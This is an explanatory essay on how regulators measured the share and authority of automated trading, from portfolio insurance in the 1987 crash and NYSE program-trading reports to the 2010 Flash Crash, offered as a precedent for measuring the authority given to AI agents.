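# Algorithmic trading as a precedent for measuring the authority given to automated systems

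## What is delegated when a computer trades, and what a share of trading counts

In algorithmic trading, or automated trading, a computer generates, routes or manages orders without a person entering each one. It spread through stock and futures markets from the 1980s and came to dominate many of them. At CME Group, the Chicago futures exchange operator, automated orders made up 72.9 percent of volume in the busiest stock-index contract between November 2016 and October 2018. The figure is from *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), a staff paper of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

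Figures that exact arrived late. Computers had taken over most trading years before any regulator could measure their share of it. How regulators eventually did so is relevant to a similar question about how much authority AI agents hold. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions through software tools, choosing the steps themselves. Trading offers a long record of attempts to count what machines do, but most of those attempts counted volume, which is a different quantity from authority.

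### Orders, books and contracts

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a set quantity of something. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. A limit order sets the worst price its owner will accept, and it stays open if nobody will meet that price. According to a staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, an individual investor usually places an order with a broker, who sends it to an exchange or another trading center to be executed.

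Waiting orders sit in an order book, a list of bids and offers for one product, ranked by price. Suppose an order to sell 50 shares at $10.02 is waiting in the book, and an order arrives to buy 30 shares at that price. The exchange computer that receives and pairs orders, called the matching engine, matches the two, and 20 shares stay on offer. The order that was waiting is the passive side of the trade, and the order that arrived is the aggressive side.

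A market maker is a trader who keeps both a bid and an offer in the book and hopes to earn the gap between them, here two cents a share. The risk is that the price falls before the market maker can sell shares it has just bought.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something (cattle, crude oil, the value of a stock index) on a later date at a price the two parties fix now. Exchanges measure futures volume in contracts. Every trade has two sides, a buyer and a seller.

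### The steps a firm can hand over

Each order involves a series of choices, and a firm can give a computer any of them. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), a proposed rule, lists many of these choices: whether to place an order at all, the product, the venue, the type of order, the timing, the price, the quantity, the sequence of orders, the division of an order into smaller pieces, the number of orders, and the handling of an order after it reaches the market. For most purposes, the main choices are what to trade, when, at what price, how to split the order, and when to stop.

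Three common kinds of program take over different parts of this work. Firms divide it differently, so the table gives a typical case of each kind.

| Step | Execution algorithm | Automated market maker | Self-adjusting strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to trade | A person picks the product, the direction and the total | A person picks the products; the program quotes both to buy and to sell | The program picks, from a range a person has approved |
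| When | The program, inside a time window | The program, continuously | The program |
| At what price | The program, often within a person's limit | The program | The program |
| How to split | The program | The program sets the size of each quote | The program |
| When to stop | When the order is complete or the time runs out | No natural end; position limits or a person stop it | No natural end; loss and position limits or a person stop it |

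An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large order chosen by a person into many small ones and decides when to send them. SEC staff (2014) explained that institutional investors use these programs because sending a very large order all at once would move the price against them. A pension fund manager who wants to sell 500,000 shares has already made the investment decision, and the program decides only the size and timing of the smaller orders.

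People delegate more to the automated market maker. They choose its products and cap its inventory, but it sets prices on both sides of the book and revises them as the market moves, and whether it buys or sells depends on who trades with it. They delegate still more to a self-adjusting strategy, which also re-estimates its trading rules from recent results and may drop a signal that has stopped working or shift money between products. The people in charge have approved a method for finding rules, but they may never have seen the rule that produced a given order.

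Authority rises roughly from left to right across the table when measured by discretion, but not necessarily when measured by money. A market maker that may hold at most 200 shares can do less damage than an execution algorithm with half a million shares to sell.

Legal definitions leave out most of these distinctions. European Union law covers trading in which an algorithm sets individual parameters of an order with limited or no human intervention, and the *algorithmic trading* entry in the handbook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority uses the same wording. Under the British rule reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, an automated decision at any one stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order is enough to meet that test. The CFTC's proposal was about as broad, since it exempted an order only if a person typed in every parameter and left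 no further discretion to a computer.

So a program that picks only the timing and a program that picks everything fall into the same category. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), a notice to the exchange's users, has the same effect, because if a person types in an order and an execution algorithm feeds it to the matching engine, the resulting orders count as automated.

European law's definition of algorithmic trading excludes systems that only route orders to venues. The CFTC proposed to include them, arguing that a faulty router can disrupt a market about as badly as any other faulty program. Its proposed definition excluded the opposite case, in which a program decides what to buy and when but a person enters the order by hand, though the agency asked for comments on whether to include it. The proposal never became law, because the CFTC withdrew it in *Regulation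 Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

### Authority and volume

From here on, delegated authority means the decisions a system may make and carry out without a person approving each one, together with any limits its owner has set on them. Firms enforce many of these limits through pre-trade risk limits, which are checks that block an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds a set size, price or exposure.

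European rules come close to listing what one would have to measure to describe a trading program's authority, and a share of trading volume includes none of it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016) requires a firm, before it deploys a trading algorithm, to set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of venues it sends orders to. Those limits describe how much money and access the program has. The same regulation separates algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that only carry out the decision, which is at least a rough measure of discretion.

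Two programs can each trade 1,000 contracts on the same day with very different authority. One is an execution algorithm told to sell 1,000 contracts before the close and never below a certain price. The other may buy or sell in forty products, hold up to 20,000 contracts and decide when to close its positions. Both add the same amount to the automated total. If the second program's firm doubles its position limit overnight, the program's authority increases at once, but the automated share doesn't change until the program uses the higher limit. A program with permission to sell a firm's whole portfolio in an emergency adds nothing to the total in a year without emergencies.

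An automated order is still evidence that somebody delegated at least one step, so under a fixed definition, a rising share of volume shows that automated order entry is taking a larger part of the market. The share does not measure how many steps were delegated or what limits were set. A market could move from simple execution algorithms to self-adjusting strategies with no change in its automated share.

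Hand-typed signals also complicate the concept of authority. A trader who types in a program's suggestions approves each order, so the program has no delegated authority under the definition above. But if the trader has not rejected a suggestion in a year, the approval is close to a formality. Checking for this would require a record of rejected suggestions, and order data contain only the orders sent.

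### Messages, orders, trades and sides

Even measuring volume alone requires choosing a unit. One order can produce several messages, such as the submission, price changes and a cancellation. It can lead to no trade, one trade or dozens, and each trade can be for one contract or hundreds.

The measured share of trading can more than double depending on whether one counts value, trades or orders. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, covered 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. It identified firms whose main business was high-frequency trading, which is very fast automated trading by firms for their own account, with many orders and short holding periods. That month, the same firms accounted for 24 percent of the value traded, 30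 percent of the trades and 58 percent of the orders. Other definitions of high-frequency trading give different totals.

This is probably because, by these percentages, the high-frequency firms sent more than three times as many orders per trade as everyone else, and their average trade was about a quarter smaller. *Esma Struggles to Define HFT* (Flanagan, 2014) reports that the data set held around 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, which is about 43 messages per trade.

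The best unit depends on the purpose. An exchange worried about the load on its computers should count messages, while somebody who wants to know whose money is changing hands should count value. Counting orders can overstate the authority given to a program. Each order reflects a decision of some sort, but a program that replaces its quote a thousand times under one fixed rule has hardly received a thousand times the authority. When orders carry no label, analysts use public message counts as a proxy for automation. SEC staff, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, warned that high message rates and bursts of cancellations also pick up a great deal of computer-assisted trading that is not high-frequency trading.

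Each trade has two sides, so automation can be measured in two ways. The automated share is the percentage of volume, counted by side, that comes from automated orders. The participation rate is the percentage of trades with an automated party on at least one side. Suppose that 60 percent of sides are automated and that orders meet at random. Then both sides are automated in 36 percent of trades (0.6 × 0.6), both are manual in 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), and the remaining 48 percent are mixed. The automated share is 60 percent (36 plus half of 48), but the participation rate is 84 percent (36 plus all 48).

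"Machines do 60 percent of the trading" and "machines take part in 84 percent of trades" can therefore describe the same day. Comparing the first measure from one year with the second from the next would make automation appear to rise sharply even if it had not changed.

Haynes and Roberts published both the sides and the pairings for individual contracts, so this can be checked against real markets. The contracts below are live cattle and the E-mini S&P 500, the stock-index contract mentioned at the start. All figures are percentages of volume, and the observed rows add up to slightly less than 100 because some trading happens off the electronic platform.

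| | Automated share | Machine with machine | Mixed | Manual with manual | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing at 60 | 60.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 | 16.0 | 84.0 |
| Live cattle, 2016–18 | 60.4 | 37.0 | 46.7 | 16.0 | 83.7 |
| Random pairing at 72.9 | 72.9 | 53.1 | 39.5 | 7.3 | 92.7 |
| E-mini S&P 500, 2016–18 | 72.9 | 55.3 | 35.1 | 8.9 | 90.4 |

Live cattle fits random pairing almost perfectly. In the E-mini, trades between two machines or between two people were somewhat more common than expected by chance. This seems to be because the contract combines two kinds of trading that are automated to different degrees. Most of its volume is in outright trades, which involve a single expiry date, and 77 percent of that volume was automated. A smaller part is in spread trades, which involve two or more expiry dates (or products) together, and only 32 percent of that was automated.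 Within each kind, the published pairings are within about a percentage point of random.

Random pairing is an assumption, and without it, the participation rate is much harder to infer from the automated share. A 60 percent share would mean a participation rate of 60 percent if machines traded only with machines, but 100 percent if every manual order met a machine.

### What a count needs

Any such count needs a definition of algorithmic trading, a label or a way to infer one, and a point at which to collect the data. The definition determines whether cases such as the router and the hand-typed signal count as algorithmic, so two regulators that treat these cases differently will get different totals from the same market.

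CME requires each order to carry a field, the manual order indicator, that marks it as manual or automated. Where orders carry no such field, analysts have to infer which ones are automated from a firm's main business or from how quickly it cancels its orders, as Bouveret and colleagues did.

A single exchange can collect trading data easily because every electronic order passes through its matching engine. ESMA had to assemble its data from nine national authorities because trading was spread over many venues. Data on authority is harder to collect than data on volume. An order reaches the matching engine with a price, a quantity and perhaps a label, but without the position limit or instructions behind it. Those are in the trading firm's own systems, and a regulator who wanted to count them would have to start there.

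## From program trading to electronic exchanges, 1987 to early 2010

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8 percent. President Reagan appointed a task force led by Nicholas Brady, an investment banker and former senator, and gave it 60 days to find out what had happened. In its report, usually called the Brady report, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, a strategy in which pension funds and other large investors sold stocks according to a formula.

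A computer calculated the size of each sale, but people could still decide whether to go ahead. This makes the episode an odd but useful first case of automation in markets, because investigators obtained figures for both the sales the formula required and the sales investors made.

### The selling rule

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, so owning a put on a stock portfolio limits how much the investor can lose. Portfolio insurance imitated this protection without using a put. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a former member of the task force's staff describes it as a "sell low and buy high" strategy whose trading losses were supposed to be less than the price of the option.

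In rough outline, the client and its adviser first chose a floor and a period. A model then gave the fraction of the portfolio to hold in stocks at every level of the market, with the rest in cash. After each market move, the adviser compared the actual fraction with the model's and traded the difference, selling stocks after a fall and buying after a rise.

Under such a rule, the investor's holdings can change sharply as the index moves, as can be calculated with the standard option formula, Black-Scholes. For each share to be protected, the investor holds N(d) shares, where d = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T). Here S is the index level, K the floor, r the interest rate, σ the expected volatility, T the time left in years, and N the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d into a fraction between 0 and 1. The table uses made-up but ordinary inputs: a one-year floor at an index level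 of 100, volatility of 18 percent and interest at 6 percent.

| Index level | Shares held per 100 protected |
|---|---|
| 110 | 83 |
| 100 | 66 |
| 90 | 44 |
| 80 | 21 |

A 10 percent fall in the index therefore means selling more than 20 of every 100 protected shares, which matches the task force's description of the typical model.

Most insurers sold stock index futures instead of stocks because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. Several of the main advisers were authorized to trade only futures and had no access to their clients' shares, so their selling began on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the prices of futures and the underlying stocks, then bought the cheap futures and sold baskets of stocks through DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's automated system for handling orders.

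The rule was reasonable for one small fund but caused trouble when many investors used it, because each sale pushed prices down a little and lower prices required further sales from everyone with a similar model. The task force put the assets under portfolio insurance at $60 billion to $90 billion, after more than fourfold growth during 1987.

### What the formulas required and what investors sold

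Prices had already fallen about 10 percent between Wednesday, October 14, and Friday, October 16. The task force named two triggers, an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a bill in Congress to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. It then applied the rule to the lower estimate of insured assets, $60 billion. The rule called for insurers to sell 20 percent of that, or $12 billion, and by the task force's count they had sold less than $4 billion.

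That count seems to cover only futures, where sales over the three days total about $3.6 billion. Including the stock sales that the task force listed for Thursday and Friday brings the total to about $4.4 billion. Either way, insurers started Monday with most of the required selling still to do. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks, which the task force called an extreme case. Other traders could see that the insurers had fallen behind, and some sold ahead of them.

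On Monday, insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of stock, and three of them sold just under $2 billion of stock directly. Their share of the day's trading depends heavily on the total one chooses:

| October 19, 1987 | Portfolio insurers' sales | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 futures, without floor market makers | $4 billion | about $10 billion | over 40% |
| S&P 500 futures, everyone | $4 billion | almost $20 billion | about 21% |
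| Stocks on the New York exchange | just under $2 billion | just under $21 billion | about 9% |
| Both markets together | just under $6 billion | almost $41 billion | about 15% |

The task force quoted the 40 percent figure, which leaves out floor market makers. Leaving them out is defensible, since they mostly pass contracts along within the day, but a reader who saw only that figure would overestimate the insurers' share. In New York, the insurers weren't the largest group of sellers. Among the large institutions in the task force's sample, mutual funds sold about $2.2 billion of stock on Monday, and short-term traders sold about as much as the insurers did.

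So volume alone can't make the case against portfolio insurance. The task force relied more on the timing of insurers' sales and on their selling with little regard to price. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m. on Monday, insurers sold about $1.3 billion in futures and $900 million in stock, while the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. On Tuesday, the CME suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. After futures reopened, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

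That comes close to an experiment, but the suspension changed several things at once. It also removed the alarming sight of futures trading far below stocks, and it took away a cheaper alternative to stocks for buyers. Other evidence also suggests that portfolio insurance was only one cause of the decline. London's market was down 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York opened. The task force treated the formulas as having made an existing decline much worse.

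Its evidence came from account records. Staff assembled databases of individual transactions from the stock, futures and options exchanges. For New York stocks, these covered broker-dealers, large institutions and every trade sent through DOT. For futures, they covered every transaction, broken down by customer, and large traders' positions at the end of each day. The staff checked the data against information that investors and exchanges had given the SEC and the CFTC, and they interviewed market participants to learn the reasons for the trades. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Crunching’ the Numbers Key to Brady Mission*, 44 people worked through hundreds of interviews and millions of trades, some of them working 20-hour days.

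The sample of large institutions left out individual investors, some sizable broker-dealers and any institution trading less than $10 million a day. For the trading it covered, the method was strong because staff could connect a sale to a customer and the customer to a strategy, but the work was slow and began after the crash.

The task force estimated that the formulas required $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode. Portfolio insurers sold much less, partly because people intervened. One client began selling stocks as well as futures at about 10:30 on Monday morning, sent in 13 baskets of almost $100 million each, and stopped at about 2:00 p.m. Where clients could still refuse to follow the model, as this one did, it had little delegated authority in the strict sense, but its instructions strongly influenced investors because they had committed to the rule in advance.

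The $12 billion estimate would have been the most useful figure before the crash. Calculating it requires only the amount of money following the rule and how much the rule trades for a given price change, neither of which can be determined from trading volume. The task force recommended coordinated trading halts, which became known as circuit breakers, and information systems to monitor transactions across related markets. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began more narrowly, with a daily count of program trades.

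### The program trading reports

In May 1988, the New York Stock Exchange began requiring its members to file a log of their program trades within two business days of each trade. The logs covered trades for customers and for the firms' own accounts, including trades on other markets, but members did not have to identify the customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Requires Reports on Daily Program Trades*. One money manager quoted in the article welcomed the rule because he thought people were blaming program trading for price moves it had not caused.

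The figures first became public that August. According to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Now Reports Program Trades Weekly*, they came out monthly until another sharp market fall in October 1989 renewed anger at program trading, and the exchange then released them weekly.

The New York Stock Exchange defined program trading as either index arbitrage or any strategy involving the related purchase or sale of 15 or more stocks worth at least $1 million in total. In a filing published as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007), the exchange explained that it wrote the rule after the 1987 crash with coordinated professional strategies in mind, particularly trading between stocks and futures, and chose $1 million because that size seemed significant at the time.

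Nothing in the definition refers to a computer. This put some common cases on the wrong side of the line for anyone who wanted to read the reports as a measure of automation:

| Case | Program trade? | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| A fund manager picks 40 stocks worth $5 million, and clerks enter the orders by hand | Yes | No |
| An execution algorithm sells 500,000 shares of one company in small pieces | No | Yes |
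| A market-making program quotes one stock all day | No | Yes |
| A model trades a linked basket of 20 stocks worth $800,000 | No, until the threshold went | Yes |

A program trading a single stock could send thousands of orders a day without adding to the count, because the count covered only baskets of stocks. The exchange said that by 2007 most firms used algorithms for ordinary orders as well as for complicated strategies. It wanted to exclude many of these algorithms from the count, including those that simply try to match a stock's average price over the day.

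Firms told the exchange that they felt obliged to report any computer-driven strategy that met the technical definition, even if nobody had intended it as a program trade. But coordinated baskets worth less than $1 million went unreported. The exchange proposed replacing the dollar threshold with a test of whether the trades formed one coordinated strategy. The SEC received no comments on the proposal.

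The published percentage also counted some shares twice. Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 18.7 Percent of NYSE Volume During July 10-July 14*, a reprint of one weekly release, gives the formula as the sum of shares bought, sold and sold short in program trades, divided by total reported volume. Exchange volume ordinarily counts a share once when it changes hands. If one program sold 100 shares to another, the numerator grew by 200 and the denominator by 100, so the percentage could in theory reach 200.

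Halving the result of such a formula gives program trading's share of all buying and selling. The 18.7 percent (apparently from 2000, given the dates and the volume) becomes a little over 9. The reported weekly figure reached 56.7 percent in November 2005. Crossing Wall Street's blog post *Program Trading Accounts For 56.7% of NYSE Volume* called this "a little unnerving." If the exchange was still using the same formula, program trades made up about 28 percent of buying and selling that week.

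By April 2008 the NYSE appears to have changed how it calculated program trading's share of volume, probably by counting purchases and sales separately in the total. Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 24.2 Percent of NYSE Volume During Apr. 14-18* gives a base of 3.7 billion shares a day, but all venues together had averaged only 3.4 billion a day in NYSE-listed stocks in 2007, and the exchange itself handled less than a third of that trading by mid-2008. On a like-for-like basis, program trading's share would have fallen from about 28 percent in 2005 to 24 percent in April 2008, so comparing the published 56.7 and 24.2 percent directly would greatly overstate the drop.

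The figure also varied widely from week to week. It was 48.6 percent for June 22 to 26, 2009, according to Mondo Visione's *Correction*. The Russell stock indexes were rebalanced that week, as they are each June, and index funds trade large baskets when that happens. The $1 million threshold no longer appeared in the release.

The reports did show clearly that little program trading was index arbitrage, the kind that had caused alarm in 1987. Index arbitrage made up 11.2 percent of members' program volume in the week covered by Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 43.6 Percent of NYSE Volume During Dec. 16-Dec. 20* (2002), and 7.6 percent of the NYSE's program volume in the November 2005 week. Most of the rest was other kinds of basket trading, and several of the largest firms in the 2002 list traded mainly for customers.

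The count ended in two stages. Members filed their last daily logs in July 2009, as the exchange announced in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2009), which has the same title as the 2007 notice. From then on, the exchange relied on labels that members attached to their orders. These were less prone to error than logs written up afterward, but they covered only trades executed on the NYSE. In that June week, almost two-thirds of members' program trading had taken place elsewhere.

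The NYSE discontinued its remaining statistic in 2016, publishing the last weekly report on May 5. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2016), the exchange described its numbers as "incomplete and potentially misleading" because trading had spread across many venues and no other exchange collected similar data. The count never measured automation in its 28 years, but for most of that time it was the closest thing to an official figure.

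### From the floor to the screen

A series of rule changes and cheaper, faster computers spread trading across more venues, starting with stocks listed on NASDAQ. NASDAQ had no trading floor. Its dealers quoted prices over a computer network but often arranged trades by telephone. By the mid-1990s, private systems called electronic communication networks (ECNs) were matching orders by computer, sometimes at better prices than the dealers offered the public.

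The SEC's order handling rules of 1996 made those prices public. Dealers had to display customers' limit orders that improved on their own quotes. If a dealer offered a better price on an ECN, the public quotation had to reflect it. An ECN with a good price could now attract orders from the whole market, which made it a real competitor to the dealers. By 2010, NASDAQ stocks had traded in a highly automated way, and in many places, for more than a decade, according to the SEC's concept release on market structure (SEC, 2010), a document that asks for public comment before any rule is proposed.

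Until decimal prices were introduced in 2001, US stocks traded in sixteenths of a dollar, so the gap between the best bid and the best offer was usually at least 6.25 cents. Afterward it could be one cent. An academic study of NYSE-listed stocks, which the SEC cited, compared 1993–2000 with 2001–2008. The average cost of the gap on small trades, measured from the prices investors received, fell from 10.2 cents to 2.2 cents a share, and the number of shares available at the best prices fell from 11,130 to 2,797.

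Other things changed between those periods, so the difference can't all be attributed to decimals. But the two figures help explain the spread of execution algorithms. An order to sell 10,000 shares could often have been filled in one trade at the old quote, but at the new one it was more than three times the size available at the best price.

Trading in NYSE-listed stocks, which made up almost 80 percent of the US market by value, stayed largely on the exchange's floor until 2006. An old rule protected the floor by discouraging trade-throughs, which are trades at a price worse than one displayed on another exchange. The rule applied even if the better price came from a person who might take many seconds to respond, so fast markets had to wait for slower ones. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, limited this protection to quotes that a computer could trade against immediately.

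A quote that needed a person on the floor would lose its protection. In October 2006, the NYSE began phasing in its hybrid market, which opened its displayed quotes to fully automatic trading while keeping the floor. The SEC called Regulation NMS an important impetus for the change. Its figures for NYSE-listed stocks show what happened next:

| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
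| NYSE's average execution time for small orders | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

In the last three rows, the 2009 figures cover January to October. The number of trades rose by 662 percent, much more than the 181 percent rise in the number of shares traded, because the average trade became smaller.

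The NYSE's share of trading in its own listings fell mostly because nearly all the growth in trading took place on other venues. Multiplying its market share in January 2005 and October 2009 by each year's average daily volume gives very roughly 1.7 billion shares a day traded on the exchange in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009.

New kinds of traders appeared once matching was automatic. Many exchanges paid a small rebate on orders that waited in the book and charged a fee on orders that traded against them. Regulation NMS capped the fee at 0.3 cents a share. Exchanges also rented trading firms space for their computers beside the matching engine, and some engines responded in about 300 microseconds. The SEC observed that rebates and speed had helped create a business for firms that traded for their own account, posted huge numbers of orders and canceled most of them. These firms did much of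 what floor specialists had done, but without the specialists' formal obligations to the market.

Futures trading also moved from pits to screens, but it was spread across fewer venues than stock trading. In 1987, CME traders still made prices face to face in a pit. The exchange opened its electronic system, Globex, in 1992, at first only for the hours when the pits were closed. In 1997 it introduced the E-mini S&P 500, a smaller version of its stock-index contract that traded on Globex during the day as well. By 2010, most of CME's futures volume had moved out of the pits.

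E-mini orders all went to one exchange, but stock orders went to many different trading venues. In September 2009, according to the SEC, the largest exchange handled 19.4 percent of US share volume. About 32 dark pools, which are trading systems that do not display their orders to the public, handled 7.9 percent, and more than 200 broker-dealers matched another 17.5 percent internally.

People can trade by hand on an electronic exchange, clicking a mouse and having the order filled in 0.7 seconds. Haynes and Roberts found that orders entered by hand made up about a quarter of E-mini volume in 2016–18, even though nearly all E-mini trading was then on Globex. The SEC's table records the automation of exchanges in detail but contains almost no information about whether people or programs were deciding to trade.

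### What the SEC knew in January 2010

The SEC came closest to addressing that question in the release's discussion of high-frequency trading. It wrote that estimates of the volume of such trading "vary widely, though they typically are 50% of total volume or higher."

The estimate is based on two news stories cited in footnote 67. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2009 that high-frequency trading accounted for more than half of US share volume, and Reuters reported in December that it accounted for 60 percent. The footnote cites no data from an exchange or from the SEC's records. The consultancy TABB Group published a higher estimate, 73 percent, in 2009.

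Elsewhere in the release, the SEC could be precise wherever a rule already required someone to report the number. It took the NYSE's execution times from reports exchanges must publish, and it compiled the dark pools' 7.9 percent from forms those systems must file every quarter. No rule required anyone to report high-frequency trading, and the NYSE's order labels identified program trades and account types rather than high-frequency trading.

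This was difficult partly because nobody had settled what to count. The SEC used "high-frequency trading" to refer to professional firms that traded for their own account and made a large number of trades each day. It listed five other traits that people often attributed to these firms: very fast programs, computers placed near the exchange along with direct data feeds, short holding periods, many canceled orders, and few positions left open overnight. It did not say how many of these traits a firm had to have, or how fast its programs had to be. A trading desk might have all five traits inside a bank that otherwise had none. The SEC decided against writing a precise definition and asked the public about particular strategies instead.

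The unit was also uncertain, because the sentences quoted in the footnote do not show whether 60 percent was a share of all buying and selling or a participation rate. If it was a participation rate and buyers and sellers were paired at random, the share would be only about 37 percent. The same conversion turns 73 percent into 48 percent. The gap between two published estimates could therefore come from differences in market, definition or arithmetic.

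Even a perfect count of high-frequency trading would have covered only part of automated trading. The SEC's description left out the execution algorithms that brokers ran for pension funds and other investors, because those algorithms trade for customers. The automated share of the stock market must therefore have been higher than the high-frequency share, but the release gave no estimate of the difference.

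The SEC nevertheless concluded that high-frequency trading was a dominant part of the market "by any measure." It may well have been right, since the published estimates all supported that conclusion and the changes in speed and trade size were hard to explain otherwise. But the SEC had no measure of its own, and it asked the public for data and analysis, with comments due by April 21, 2010. After the crash of May 6, fifteen days later, investigators had to go back to account records.

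## The crash of 6 May 2010 and its reconstruction from account records

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest, it was about 9 percent below its opening level. Traders came to call this the Flash Crash, and the term now means any very fast price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours.

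In their official joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of the CFTC and SEC traced the worst of the fall to one order to sell stock-index futures. An execution algorithm carried out the order for a mutual fund company. The algorithm had little discretion, but the company had given it no price limit.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Traders were nervous before the order arrived. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton blamed worsening economic news from Europe and wrote that buyers were already becoming hard to find by mid-afternoon. By about 2:30 Eastern time, buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

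At 2:32, the mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the stocks it owned. The joint report didn't name the company, but the *New York Times* identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*. The execution algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the contracts traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. When the company had made a sale of this size before, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, and its traders combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume.

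High-frequency traders and other short-term traders bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs bought others while selling stocks or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500 stocks. Their trades spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, competing with the algorithm for buyers. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. The high-frequency traders then traded mostly with each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all contracts traded, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The CFTC and SEC staff compared this to passing a hot potato.

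By 2:45:28, fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained in the book, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At that moment, CME's matching engine stopped trading for five seconds. An automatic safeguard triggered the pause, as it does whenever a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Stop orders are instructions to sell or buy once the price reaches a set level, and each one that executes can push the price far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The engine then reopened the market with the same kind of auction it used each morning. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

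Many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved beyond set limits, so that people could check the data and decide whether to continue. Each firm's limit was sensible, but many firms reached theirs at about the same time, which removed buyers when sellers most needed them. Some firms resumed trading with wider quotes, and others stayed out of the market.

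Orders to sell at any price then used up the remaining bids and were filled at stub quotes. Market makers posted these placeholders, some as low as a penny, to satisfy a duty to quote and never expected to trade on them. Of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98 percent changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. Many of these trades came from individual investors' orders.

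By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the fall. That evening, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, agreed to cancel trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price therefore had to accept the loss, while one who had sold at a penny got the shares back.

### How a volume rule speeds up

The company's sale went so quickly because the algorithm's pace depended on everybody else's trading. Over the three previous days, E-mini volume averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At 9 percent of that volume, or about 530 contracts a minute, the sale would have taken two hours and 20 minutes. The algorithm finished in 20 minutes, selling an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. If it was keeping to 9 percent, total volume must have averaged about 42,000 contracts a minute, seven times the usual rate.

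Trading volume is often a reasonable guide to how much selling a market can absorb, because one more seller affects the price less when many buyers and sellers are active. It fails as a guide when short-term traders pass the same contracts around, because each trade adds to volume even if nobody wants to keep the contract.

In a simple model of this effect, other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for reasons unrelated to the sale, and fast traders take each contract the algorithm sells and resell it *k* times within the same minute. If the algorithm sells *a* contracts in a minute, total volume is 10,000 + (1 + *k*)*a*, and the algorithm sells 9 percent of that in the next minute. The table starts from a minute in which 10,000 contracts traded.

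| Resales of each contract (k) | Algorithm's sales in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Eventual rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 | 989 |
| 4 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | 1,606 | 1,636 |
| 8 | 900 | 1,629 | 2,219 | 2,698 | 3,085 | 4,737 |
| 11 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | 5,280 | No limit |

The eventual rate is 900 / (1 − 0.09(1 + k)), as long as 0.09(1 + k) is below 1. If each contract changes hands more than about ten extra times a minute, the algorithm's sales keep growing until the order is complete. Demand from lasting buyers is the same in every row.

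In the real market, fast traders were also reselling contracts that came from other sellers, and nobody has published a value of k for that afternoon. But they traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds and kept only about 200, which shows that they could generate a great deal of volume with very little lasting demand. The CFTC and SEC staff concluded that the algorithm had responded to the higher volume by sending orders faster, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

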